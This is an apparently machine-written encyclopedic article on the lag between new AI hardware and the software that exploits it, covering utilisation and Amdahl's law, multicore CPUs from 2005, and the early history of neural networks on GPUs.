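# Lags between new hardware and the software that exploits it in AI progress

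## What the lag is and how it is measured

A hardware-software lag is the time between a hardware capability becoming available and software making good use of it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the hardware is mostly accelerators, chips specialised for doing many calculations at once, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A new accelerator's headline speed is usually at least twice its predecessor's, but programs written for the predecessor seldom get the full gain. Engineers first have to rewrite the innermost calculations to suit the new circuits. Other engineers then have to package the rewrites so that ordinary researchers can use them, and sometimes someone has to invent a model that runs well on the chip. This work can take months or years, and for some hardware nobody ever does it.

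The lag matters to forecasters because computing power is one of the few inputs to AI progress that they can count, using the speeds and shipment dates that chip makers publish. A forecast that assumes software can use a chip's full speed from the day it ships will place the gains too early, and may also misjudge how they build up over time. Correcting for this requires an estimate of the lag, which varies considerably depending on which events are chosen as its start and end.

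### Peak throughput, and why programs fall short of it

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a stream of instructions. Parallelism means doing many calculations at once, on many cores or on many arithmetic units within a core. GPUs are extremely parallel. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 16,384 arithmetic units. Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware*, a textbook chapter from late 2026, calculates the card's speed from that count. Each unit completes one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.52 billion cycles per second, which gives about 82.6 trillion operations per second.

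That product is the card's peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations per second it could perform if every unit were busy on every tick. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a real program achieves.

A chip can have several peak speeds. Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices (grids of numbers) in a single instruction and run faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU from its Blackwell generation, peaks at 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. A program that uses only 16-bit numbers can reach at most a quarter of the 4-bit peak, however well its programmer tunes it.

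Memory is the usual obstacle. A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from or write to its memory per second, about one trillion for the RTX 4090. In the time the card takes to read one byte, its tensor cores could perform 165 operations. A program that performs I operations for each byte it reads therefore cannot run faster than the smaller of P and I × β, where P is the chip's peak throughput and β is its memory bandwidth.

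The limit is severe when a language model writes text for a single user. For each new token (a word or word fragment), the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. With a billion parameters, the reading takes 2.2 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and the arithmetic takes 12 microseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Processing many users' requests together helps, because one pass through the parameters then serves all of them.

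A newer chip may be no faster for a single user, though. Dive into Deep Learning gives a speed of roughly 40 to 55 tokens per second for the largest conventional model that fits in a card's memory. That range is the same for the gaming card and the B200, even though the B200's 16-bit peak is almost fourteen times higher. Better-tuned code cannot remove this limit, but a mixture-of-experts model can avoid it by reading only some of its parameters for each token. Low utilisation is therefore weak evidence of a lag until one knows what the program was doing.

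Still, much of the shortfall in practice comes from code. In *How to Scale Your Model*, a guide from Google DeepMind, Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver a tenth of that when a program keeps moving parameters around in memory. The company Sail Research ran Google's Gemma 4 31B model on a TPU v6e and measured about 32% utilisation while the model processed prompts. Software tuning raised utilisation on the same chip to about 63%.

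This tuning happens in layers. The lowest layer is kernels, small and heavily tuned programs that each run one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Libraries collect kernels behind a stable interface, so a researcher can call a fast matrix multiplication without knowing how it works. The oldest well-known interface is BLAS, the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, and NVIDIA's version for its GPUs is cuBLAS. Davis (2025), in *High Performance Matrix Multiplication*, timed five ways of multiplying large matrices and found cuBLAS the fastest, ahead of a version written directly in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs. Compilers translate a program into instructions for a particular chip. Machine-learning compilers also reorder operations, fuse neighbouring kernels and plan memory use, as MLSysBook's *AI Acceleration* describes.

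### Amdahl's law

More cores speed up only the part of a program that can use them. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967, and the formula that carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here S is the speedup over a single core, p is the share of the single-core running time that can run in parallel, and n is the number of cores. The formula follows because, if the single-core run takes one unit of time, the serial part still takes 1 − p on n cores, while the parallel part takes p/n.

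If p = 0.95 and n = 64, the serial part takes 0.05 and the parallel part takes 0.95/64, or about 0.015, for a total of about 0.065. The speedup with 64 cores is therefore about 15. Doubling the cores to 128 raises it only to about 17, and no number of cores can raise it above 20.

Rewriting the program so that the parallel fraction p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the speedup on the same 64 cores from about 15 to about 39. Much of what engineers do during a hardware-software lag is finding and rewriting the few per cent of a program that the new chip cannot speed up.

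Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines tend to run bigger problems, and that the parallel part usually grows faster than the serial part. If 95% of the running time on the 64-core machine is parallel work, a single core would need about 61 times as long for the same job. AI training is closer to Gustafson's case, because developers have generally used more computing power to train larger models.

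### One matrix multiplication, eleven ways

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), by Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues, uses the multiplication of two large matrices to show how much performance ordinary software leaves unused, and its example is the best-known illustration of the point. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the four-line Python calculation in C made it 47 times faster, and the fully tuned version was 62,806 times faster than the Python.

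*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture (Leiserson, 2018), had worked through the same example with slightly different timings and more steps. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so the job takes about 137 billion operations. The machine is a rented server with 18 cores and a peak throughput of 836 billion operations per second, at which the job would take about a sixth of a second.

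| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| C, loops reordered | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops on 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work split into cache-sized tiles | 1.79 | 1.7× | 9.2% |
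| Recursive splitting | 1.30 | 1.4× | 12.6% |
| Compiler told to use the newest vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Hand-written vector instructions and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 0.97× | 40.1% |

Python is slow here because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time the statement runs, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine code once. A processor fetches memory in blocks and keeps recent ones in a cache, a small fast memory beside the core. The first C version jumped 4,096 numbers ahead at each read of one matrix, so it used little of each block it fetched. Swapping two loops fixed this without changing the arithmetic, and the share of memory requests that missed the cache fell from 7.7% to 1.0%.

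Parallel loops gave almost the full 18-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, that means more than 99.9% of the work could run in parallel, which is unusual. Even so, the gain was easy to miss. When Leiserson ran the innermost loop in parallel instead of the outermost, the job took 532 seconds, nearly ten times longer than on one core.

Tiling means working on blocks small enough to stay in the cache. *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024), a later presentation of the same case, reports that tiling cut last-level cache misses by 95%. The best tile size came from trial and error.

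The vector step is the most relevant to lags. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The server had recent ones, but the compiler did not use them by default because the program might have had to run on one of the many machines that lacked them. A programmer had to request them explicitly. Although the chip and the compiler both supported these instructions, the default settings left almost half the speed unused.

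The hardware is the same in every row of the table, but the running time falls by a factor of 53,292. Leiserson reasonably told his students not to expect gains of that size elsewhere, since matrix multiplication is about as well suited to parallel hardware as a calculation can be. It also accounts for most of the computation in a neural network. No row clearly marks where software begins to make good use of the server, so the measured lag depends on the threshold. Software reaches 5% of peak performance several rewrites before it reaches 40%.

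### Four clocks

People who quote "the lag" for a chip usually have one of four clocks in mind.

The lag from announcement to volume shipment is the time between a company unveiling a chip and customers receiving it in quantity. It mostly measures manufacturing time, but it comes up in discussions of software because announcement dates are easy to look up.

The interval from shipment to first demonstration ends when a team shows that the hardware's new capability works on a real task, often with code that few others could have written. Alex Krizhevsky's hand-written GPU code for image-recognition networks is the standard example in AI.

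The lag from demonstration to mature library ends when people without the skill the demonstration required can get most of the hardware's benefit. According to Austin and colleagues, libraries such as Theano and TensorFlow reached that point for Krizhevsky's kind of network within a couple of years.

The lag from shipment to first frontier model ends when a developer trains a frontier model on the chip or serves one widely from it. A frontier model is among the most capable or most compute-intensive models at its release. Forecasters of AI capability are mostly interested in this lag. It overlaps the previous two lags because a well-staffed laboratory can write its own kernels and train a model long before a mature library exists.

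Blackwell shows how widely measurements of the lag can differ. NVIDIA announced the generation in March 2024, and customers began receiving it in volume around the end of that year. Its tensor cores had more than twice the throughput of the previous generation's, but the units around them improved less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this mattered for attention, the operation in which a language model weighs each token against the others, because attention alternates matrix multiplications with a step that computes many exponentials. On Blackwell, the exponentials and on-chip memory traffic became the bottleneck, much as Amdahl's law would predict when only one part of a job gets faster.

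The remedy was FlashAttention-4, the latest in a series of attention kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) breaks one block of work into 2,048 clock cycles of matrix multiplication, 1,536 of memory traffic and 2,048 of exponentials. If those ran one after another, the tensor cores would be busy 36% of the time. FlashAttention-4 overlaps them and replaces the slow exponential instruction with an approximation built from faster ones. The October 2026 paper reduced idle time further, to the point where removing every remaining idle cycle would add only about 3.7% to the kernel's throughput.

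FlashAttention-4 appeared in the first half of 2026. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a version for Blackwell's 4-bit numbers, which existed by September 2026. Comparing these dates with the hardware's shipment dates gives the following lags.

| Clock, as applied to Blackwell | From | To | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to volume shipment | March 2024 | About the end of 2024 | About 9 months |
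| Shipment to demonstration, 16-bit attention | About the end of 2024 | First half of 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Shipment to demonstration, 4-bit attention | About the end of 2024 | September 2026 | About 21 months |
| Announcement to a kernel near its ceiling | March 2024 | October 2026 | About 31 months |

Blackwell's lag can be measured as nine months or as more than two and a half years, depending on the milestone. These rows count only published kernels. A laboratory's private code, or a kernel in one of NVIDIA's closed libraries, could have reached the demonstration milestone earlier without outsiders knowing. The lag for mature libraries is arguably still growing, since most people cannot yet install a research kernel close to its ceiling and use it without further attention. The date of the first frontier model depends on what developers choose to disclose about their training runs.

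### Why the dates mislead

The start date of a lag can be ambiguous. Between a chip's announcement and its general availability, favoured customers get samples, then cloud access opens on a limited basis, then the chip ships in volume. Any of these stages could reasonably count as the date the capability "became available". The product name may also be ambiguous. Blackwell covers both data-centre chips and the consumer RTX 5090, so "Blackwell support" could mean support for either. The data-centre chip has a separate on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplication, which kernels tuned for the consumer card cannot fully exploit. *MpFA* (2026), a paper on attention kernels for the data-centre version, gives this difference as the reason new kernels were necessary.

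Survivorship is a worse problem because it consistently makes lags look shorter. Only lags that ended have a known length. Hardware that never found its software drops out of the record, so the average lag among famous chips is too short. Suppose three of five new designs find good software after one, two and three years, and the other two never do. The average among the successes is two years. Across all five designs the median is three years, and there is no average because two of the lags never end. Austin and colleagues call the TPU a resounding success, but they note that it could have been an expensive failure if interest in neural networks had faded, or if researchers had moved to methods that the chip's fairly rigid design did not suit. A history of successful chips would leave out that outcome. Ideas for models drop out of the record in the same way. Austin and colleagues note that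 promising ones routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. Leaving out recent chips whose lags have not yet ended also shortens the average, though this problem is milder.

Software work that starts before a chip ships distorts the figures too. Designers have to predict which algorithms will be in use when the first chips arrive, often two to three years ahead, and chip makers can spend that time writing kernels against simulators and early samples. If a team starts a year before shipment and needs eighteen months, the lag measured from shipment is six months. That is the correct lag, but it is only a third of the time the software took to develop. Measuring from shipment also makes companies that design chips and models together look faster than everyone else, when part of their advantage is an earlier start.

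### Hardware overhang, smoothing and bunching

A lag is a length of time, while a hardware overhang is the amount of existing computing capacity that current software cannot yet turn into capability. The 18-core server running plain Python at a thousandth of a per cent of its peak is a small example of an overhang. Lag and overhang can vary independently, since a short lag across millions of chips can leave more capacity idle than a long lag on a chip that few people bought.

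Writers on AI use "overhang" in at least two other ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software for them. Many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first. The essayist Gwern applies the term to experiments that run today's programs on old machines to find out what those machines could have done all along. One estimate is that modern chess software could have beaten the world champion on a 1994 desktop computer. Arguments about overhang often mix the two senses, and the idle capacity each describes can differ by orders of magnitude.

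A lag can smooth progress or bunch it. Smoothing spreads the gain from a hardware step over time. If a chip ships with eight times the old peak throughput, and software doubles the usable speed in each of the next three years, users see three moderate gains instead of one large jump. Bunching concentrates the gains of several years into a short period. If three generations of chips each double the peak, but no program can use the extra speed until somebody finds the right algorithm in the fourth year, users see no gain for three years and then an eightfold gain at once.

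Both stories contain a lag of about three years, but the software arrives in instalments in one and all at once in the other, so the length of a lag does not predict the pattern. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues expected that, in the years after chip miniaturisation slows, gains from software, algorithms and hardware design would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", which could describe either pattern.

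## Multicore processors, 2005 onward

One of the best-documented hardware-software lags began around 2005. Makers of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most programs, had stopped making each core much faster and started putting more cores on a chip. Most programs at the time could use only one core. Fourteen years later, the average desktop program used about three cores at once while it was working.

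### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about four decades, software got faster without programmers changing it. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, puts the gain at about 1.4 times a year, or roughly a million-fold in all. Much of it came from clock speed, which rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz. Wider arithmetic and cores that handle several instructions at once also contributed. Multicore chips provided the last factor, about 32, but a program that runs on one core gets none of that gain.

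Clock speeds could rise for so long because of Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is proportional to f × C × V², where f is the clock frequency, C the capacitance (the charge moved per volt) and V the voltage. Each generation of chips shrank a transistor's dimensions by about 30%, so twice as many fitted in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell by about 30%, and the clock could run 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor therefore changed by a factor of 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², or about a half, so a chip with twice as many transistors used about the same power and ran no hotter.

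This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because low-voltage transistors leak too much current. With V fixed, the same calculation gives 1.4 × 0.7, or about 1, so every generation would have doubled the heat per square millimetre.

*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), an essay printed in March 2005, gave the warning that many programmers remember. Intel had passed 2 GHz in August 2001, and on the earlier trend it would have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005. Instead it was selling 3.4 GHz chips, and it had dropped its plans for a 4 GHz chip in the autumn of 2004. Transistor counts were still growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors to add cores.

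Sutter argued that the old sources of speed (faster clocks, more efficient execution and bigger caches) had all helped programs with a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions. Of the new sources, only bigger caches would help them. A single-threaded program on a 100-core chip could use at most a hundredth of the chip's processing capacity. To use the rest, programmers would have to split the program's work into threads that run at the same time.

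Writing software for multiple cores is hard mainly because threads interfere with each other. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait while another finishes, but waiting wastes the extra cores. Such errors are also hard to find. Sutter had met many teams whose programs passed long stress tests and ran perfectly at customer sites until somebody installed a machine with more than one processor. Some compilers could parallelise old code automatically, but he expected little from them.

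He also gave a rule of thumb that a new software technology takes at least seven years to become solid enough for broad use. Counting from the dual-core desktop chips of 2005, multicore programming would reach that point in 2012 at the earliest.

### How many cores desktop programs kept busy

Five years into that period, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, repeated a study from 2000 to see whether programmers had followed the hardware. Their measure, thread-level parallelism (TLP), is the average number of threads running at once, ignoring the time when nothing runs:

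TLP = (1·c₁ + 2·c₂ + … + n·cₙ) / (1 − c₀)

Here cᵢ is the share of time during which exactly i threads run, and n is the most threads the machine can run at once. When QuickTime played a small video, the machine was idle for 50% of the time, ran one thread for 38%, two for 10% and three for 2%. That gives a TLP of 0.64/0.50, or about 1.3.

The main test machine was a 2009 Mac Pro with eight cores, each able to run two threads, so the maximum TLP was 16. The researchers worked through each program by hand at least five times, following a fixed script, while the operating system logged every switch between threads. If a program existed for both Windows 7 and Apple's OS X, they tested it on both.

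| Type of program | Examples | Average TLP | Average GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Word, Excel, Adobe Reader | 1.2 | 11% |
| Media playback | iTunes, QuickTime | 1.5 | 22% |
| 3D games | Call of Duty 4, Crysis | 1.6 | 69% |
| Web browsing | Firefox, Safari | 2.0 | 16% |
| Image authoring | Photoshop, Maya | 2.1 | 12% |
| Video work on the GPU | Badaboom, PowerDirector | 2.2 | 62% |
| Video work on the CPU | Handbrake, PowerDirector | 7.4 | 9% |

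The study from 2000 had found that a second processor made programs more responsive, but that few programs could use more than two. Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were still enough for most programs. Programs did use many threads, and Firefox created 522 in one test. But programmers mostly used threads to organise the program, for instance to keep windows and menus responsive, so the threads seldom ran at the same time. Office programs had improved slightly since 2000, mainly because the virus scanner now ran on another core.

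Some of these low scores reflect a lack of need more than a lag. One modern core was already fast enough for a word processor, so its users would not have noticed the extra capacity. Photoshop's TLP had fallen since 2000, which Blake and colleagues attribute to faster single cores.

Programmers had parallelized software for tasks that kept users waiting. The video converter Handbrake processed 12.5 frames per second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight, which is roughly linear scaling. Its encoder hit an internal bottleneck beyond eight or nine threads. Badaboom, a rival converter, did the same kind of job on the GPU, keeping it 95% busy while using an average of only 1.3 CPU threads.

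The next measurement came nine years later, when *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications* (Feng, Pal and colleagues, 2019) found an average TLP of 3.1, with most programs reaching 12 threads at some moment. The 32 results from 2010 average about 2.2, so TLP rose by about 4% a year. That rate is only rough, because the programs differ and the later set includes newer uses such as cryptocurrency mining. Still, software adjusted very slowly to a change that chip makers had announced in advance.

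### Machine learning on many cores

Machine-learning researchers had a better reason to adapt because their programs ran for hours or days, and some researchers started early. In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006), Chu, Kim and colleagues proposed one method for parallelizing many algorithms. They observed that many learning algorithms spend most of their time computing sums over the training examples. For example, fitting a straight line to data requires two sums, A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ xᵢyᵢ, where xᵢ holds the inputs of example i and yᵢ is its output. The solution is A⁻¹b. Each core can compute its share of both sums independently, and one core then adds up the partial results. The answer is the same as on one core, apart from rounding.

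They wrote ten algorithms this way, including a small neural network. On a machine with two processors, the programs ran about 1.9 times faster than on one. On a simulator of a future multicore chip, built with Intel's help, the neural network ran 15.5 times faster on 16 cores and 54 times faster on 64. This simulated demonstration came before the chip it was meant for, so its lag, measured from shipment, would be negative.

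Those figures compare each program with a one-core version of the same algorithm, which makes the gains look larger. To avoid locks, Chu and colleagues used batch gradient descent, which reads all the training data before each adjustment to the model. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the model after every example or small group of examples, and usually needs far fewer passes through the data. A 54-fold speedup of the slower method may therefore be a much smaller gain over the best single-core program. Chih-Jen Lin, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, later cautioned in lecture slides that an algorithm can be written in a parallel framework and still be hard to implement efficiently. In the versions of map-reduce that run on clusters, repeated disk access slowed any algorithm that needed many passes.

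Locks were the obstacle to running SGD on many cores. If a core must lock the model's parameters while it reads them, computes a correction and writes it, the other cores spend their time waiting. *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) removed the locks. Each core repeatedly picks a random example, reads the parameters that the example involves, computes a correction and adds it to those parameters, whatever the other cores are doing. The hardware can complete each addition to a parameter as one indivisible step, so no addition is lost. The remaining danger is that a core bases its correction on values that another core has changed in the meantime.

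This does little harm when the problem is sparse, meaning that each example involves few parameters. To learn from one person's rating of one film, a program adjusts only the numbers that describe that person and that film. In the Netflix data set of 100 million ratings, an update shares a parameter with at most about 0.25% of the others. Niu and colleagues proved that the method then needs almost as few steps as SGD on one core, provided there are fewer cores than roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters, which is about 30 cores for a million parameters.

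In a test on ten cores, Hogwild finished 20 passes over the Netflix data in 301 seconds. A scheme in which cores took turns writing needed 2,569 seconds to reach the same accuracy, and was 62% slower than a single core working alone. Hogwild's speedup over one core was about ninefold for matching names in web data, but only threefold for a text-classification task in which examples often overlapped.

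The method is poorly suited to ordinary neural networks. Each training example changes nearly all the parameters, so updates overlap almost completely. The proof also assumes a convex problem, in which any local minimum is a global minimum, and training a neural network is not convex.

### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve GPUs

Google tried out-of-date updates on neural networks anyway, at a much larger scale. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software, DistBelief, which could spread training over thousands of machines. Its best-known product was a network that learned to recognise cats from unlabelled images. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) reports that the network was trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores, using 10 million images from YouTube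 videos. It had a billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million.

One copy of the network filled 169 machines. Five copies ran in parallel, each on its own fifth of the images, and exchanged updates through parameter servers, which stored the network's current parameters. No copy waited for another, so a broken machine delayed only one of the five. The best single unit in the finished network distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, against 64.8% for always guessing "no face". After Le and colleagues trained it further on labelled images, the network identified objects from 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

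By this point, seven years after the first dual-core desktop chips, CPU software had arguably caught up, but the success was short-lived. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of the same kind on a few servers with gaming GPUs. Other groups had already used such GPUs for smaller networks. Andrew Ng co-wrote this paper, the Google papers and the 2006 map-reduce paper, so the switch to GPUs happened partly within one group of researchers.

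| Training run | Machines | Processors | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 1,000 | 16,000 CPU cores | 1 billion | 3 days |
| Coates and colleagues, smaller | 3 | 12 GPUs | over 1 billion | a couple of days |
| Coates and colleagues, larger | 16 | 64 GPUs | 11.2 billion | about 3 days |

The runs are not an exact match, because Google's team trained all the layers together, while Coates and colleagues trained them one after another and made only two passes over the images for each of the later stages. The number of machines is also a poor guide to price. But Coates and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter network, close in design to Google's, had a unit that recognised faces with 88% accuracy, so they do not seem to have used fewer machines by accepting a worse result.

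By a rough estimate, Google's cluster had far more computing capacity than the twelve GPUs. A server core of that time could do perhaps 20 billion operations per second at its peak, which would give the cluster about 320 trillion, compared with about 12 trillion for the GPUs. If that is anywhere near right, most of the cluster's capacity was never used for training, which makes it a case of hardware overhang. The GPUs had the advantage of putting a lot of arithmetic in one place, so results had less far to travel between parts of the network.

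The GPUs computed corrections to the parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying a gigabyte of parameters between machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore bought a faster network, InfiniBand, and gave each GPU its own region of the image. Their first kernel for the main calculation reached 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the neural network so that blocks of units took input from the same patch of the image, which let them split the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications. The new kernels reached 700 to 890 billion operations per second on the same model of GPU. A single team thus closed most of this lag between hardware and software within one project.

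The larger network, with 11.2 billion parameters, performed worse than the smaller one. Its best unit for faces scored 86.5%, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and its best unit for cats scored 69.4%, compared with 73.0%. Coates and colleagues now had enough computing power to train networks of this size, but they suspected that using them well might require new algorithms.

The lag in using multicore CPUs to train neural networks ended because researchers switched to GPUs, which removed most of the reason for library writers to finish a mature CPU version for general use. A retrospective blog post, *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), notes that DistBelief never supported training across many GPUs and that newer systems had long since surpassed it, although the parameter-server idea was still in use. Someone who looked only at the history of multicore chips could record this lag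 as seven years, if the 16,000-core run counts as good use, or as never ending, if the test is a mature library. Neither entry would help much in predicting when researchers could cheaply train a billion-parameter network, because GPUs made that possible.

### Software that did adapt

Not all CPU software lagged in this way. Sutter had already written a server that copied changes between databases and scaled well over several processors. He gave each copying session its own thread, and the sessions worked independently unless they touched the same row. He gives no timings, so this is weaker evidence than Handbrake's frame rates, but the mechanism is plausible. A server handles many largely unrelated requests, so more cores let it handle more of them, even if no single request gets faster. For software like this, the lag was short or had ended before 2005, because programmers had already been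 writing it for machines with several separate processors.

Preparing data works in much the same way, because a program can usually clean one record without looking at the next. In 2011, Niu and colleagues described map-reduce clusters as a common way to preprocess large data sets, but argued that they were poorly suited to training models.

Coates and colleagues put eight CPU cores in each of their GPU servers and found that the balance between CPUs and GPUs mattered. They limited each server to four GPUs, partly because somewhere between four and eight, the rest of the machine could no longer supply enough data, power, cooling and CPU time.

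## Graphics processors and neural networks, 2004 to 2014

Researchers had been running neural networks on graphics cards for about nine years when Coates and colleagues matched Google's 16,000-core network with a few gaming GPUs in 2013. Early attempts at training ran only three or four times faster than on a CPU. In October 2012 AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky trained on two gaming cards, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In September 2014 NVIDIA released a library that let other people train such networks without writing GPU code. Most of the researchers published their timings and the hardware they used, so the causes of this lag are easier to separate than those of most other lags.

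### Arithmetic disguised as graphics

In the early 2000s, programmers could use a graphics card's arithmetic units only by having the card draw something. They could supply a short program, called a pixel shader, which the card ran once for every pixel to compute its colour. A shader could read stored images, called textures, but not the results for neighbouring pixels, so the card could process many pixels at once and in any order.

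A layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. For a batch of inputs, the sums are one matrix multiplication, W × X, where W holds the weights and X the inputs. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored W and X as two textures and used the graphics card to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader multiplied row i of W by column j of X, added up the products, and output the total as the pixel's colour.

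Oh and Jung's network searched images for text, and it ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on a CPU. The arithmetic alone was roughly 190 times faster, but about 88% of the card's time went on creating the textures, so most of the delay was in getting data into place. The twentyfold figure is hard to interpret because they do not say which CPU they used or how well they had tuned its code. They tested only running a finished network, not training one.

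Training on graphics processors followed in 2005 with *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus and Simard of Microsoft and Ian Buck, a Stanford researcher who had joined NVIDIA by the time it appeared. The paper first criticized chips built specially for machine learning as expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three had been involved in several such failures. A gaming card cost $200 to $500, and each new generation still ran the old code.

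They considered several algorithms and dropped most of them, including decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and support vector machines (SVMs), a popular classification method. These read memory too often. Neural networks suited the card, but their weights had to stay in its memory because the link from the CPU carried only a gigabyte per second and the link back was far slower. With N hidden units, training performed about 3N multiplications and additions for each number sent to the card, so the link limited training speed unless the network had at least 300 hidden units. Memory bandwidth limits a single chip in the same way.

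Training a two-layer network took about twenty different shaders. Adding up a column of numbers needed several drawing passes, because shaders could not pass results to each other. On NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra, a network with 1,000 hidden units trained 3.3 times faster than with a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's tuned library made the same Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the card was only about 1.5 times faster than good CPU code. For a network with 200 hidden units, the Pentium running Intel's library was faster than the card.

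A rival card from ATI trained up to seven times faster than the basic program. However, its 24-bit numbers were not precise enough to accumulate the tiny corrections made during training, and the error rate roughly doubled. Neither manufacturer had published how its cache worked, so Steinkraus and colleagues had to guess how to arrange their data.

In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard moved to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. These networks slide the same small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image, so that a feature learned in one place can be recognised anywhere. The researchers rearranged this operation into a single large matrix multiplication, which ran 2.4 to 3.0 times faster than the ordinary method with a tuned CPU library and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU. Switching to a GPU in 2006 would therefore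 have given perhaps a third more speed than good CPU code, but the program had to be written as a set of drawing operations.

### CUDA and the large speedups

On 8 November 2006 NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA, its system for general programming on GPUs, and a C compiler for it. The GeForce 8800 cards that supported CUDA went on sale to gamers at $449 and $599, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). Programmers received the first version in 2007. They could now write ordinary-looking code for thousands of threads instead of expressing their computations as graphics operations. Threads in the same group could exchange results through a small, fast on-chip memory.

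NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped CUDA would be used for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. The company did not have neural networks in mind. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

Some people saw early that neural networks could run on graphics processors. In *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*, Eric Tramel recalls writing a small neural network in CUDA as a student in 2007 and 2008. It ran faster than on a CPU, but he dropped the project. He had no funding, no mentor and no large data set, and one of his professors told him the field was dead.

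Andrew Ng's group at Stanford showed how much CUDA could speed up the training of far larger networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GeForce GTX 280 with 240 cores and 1 GB of memory to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, but arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time and copying took the rest. The group therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

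The graphics card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned library, and the gain grew with the size of the network. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day. The deep belief networks that other groups had recently published had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. The gain was only about tenfold for a design that worked on overlapping patches of an image, because it multiplied many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

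Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported an even larger speedup, with a convolutional network that trained 95 to 115 times faster on a GTX 285 than on a CPU. For speed, they fixed the filters at 8 × 8, because 64 weights map onto 64 threads. They also merged two kinds of layer, which cut the memory each layer needed by a factor of four, but the card's 1 GB still held only a few dozen large images at a time. The network's error rate on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, was 8.6%, worse than the 5.9% that an earlier system had reached on CPUs.

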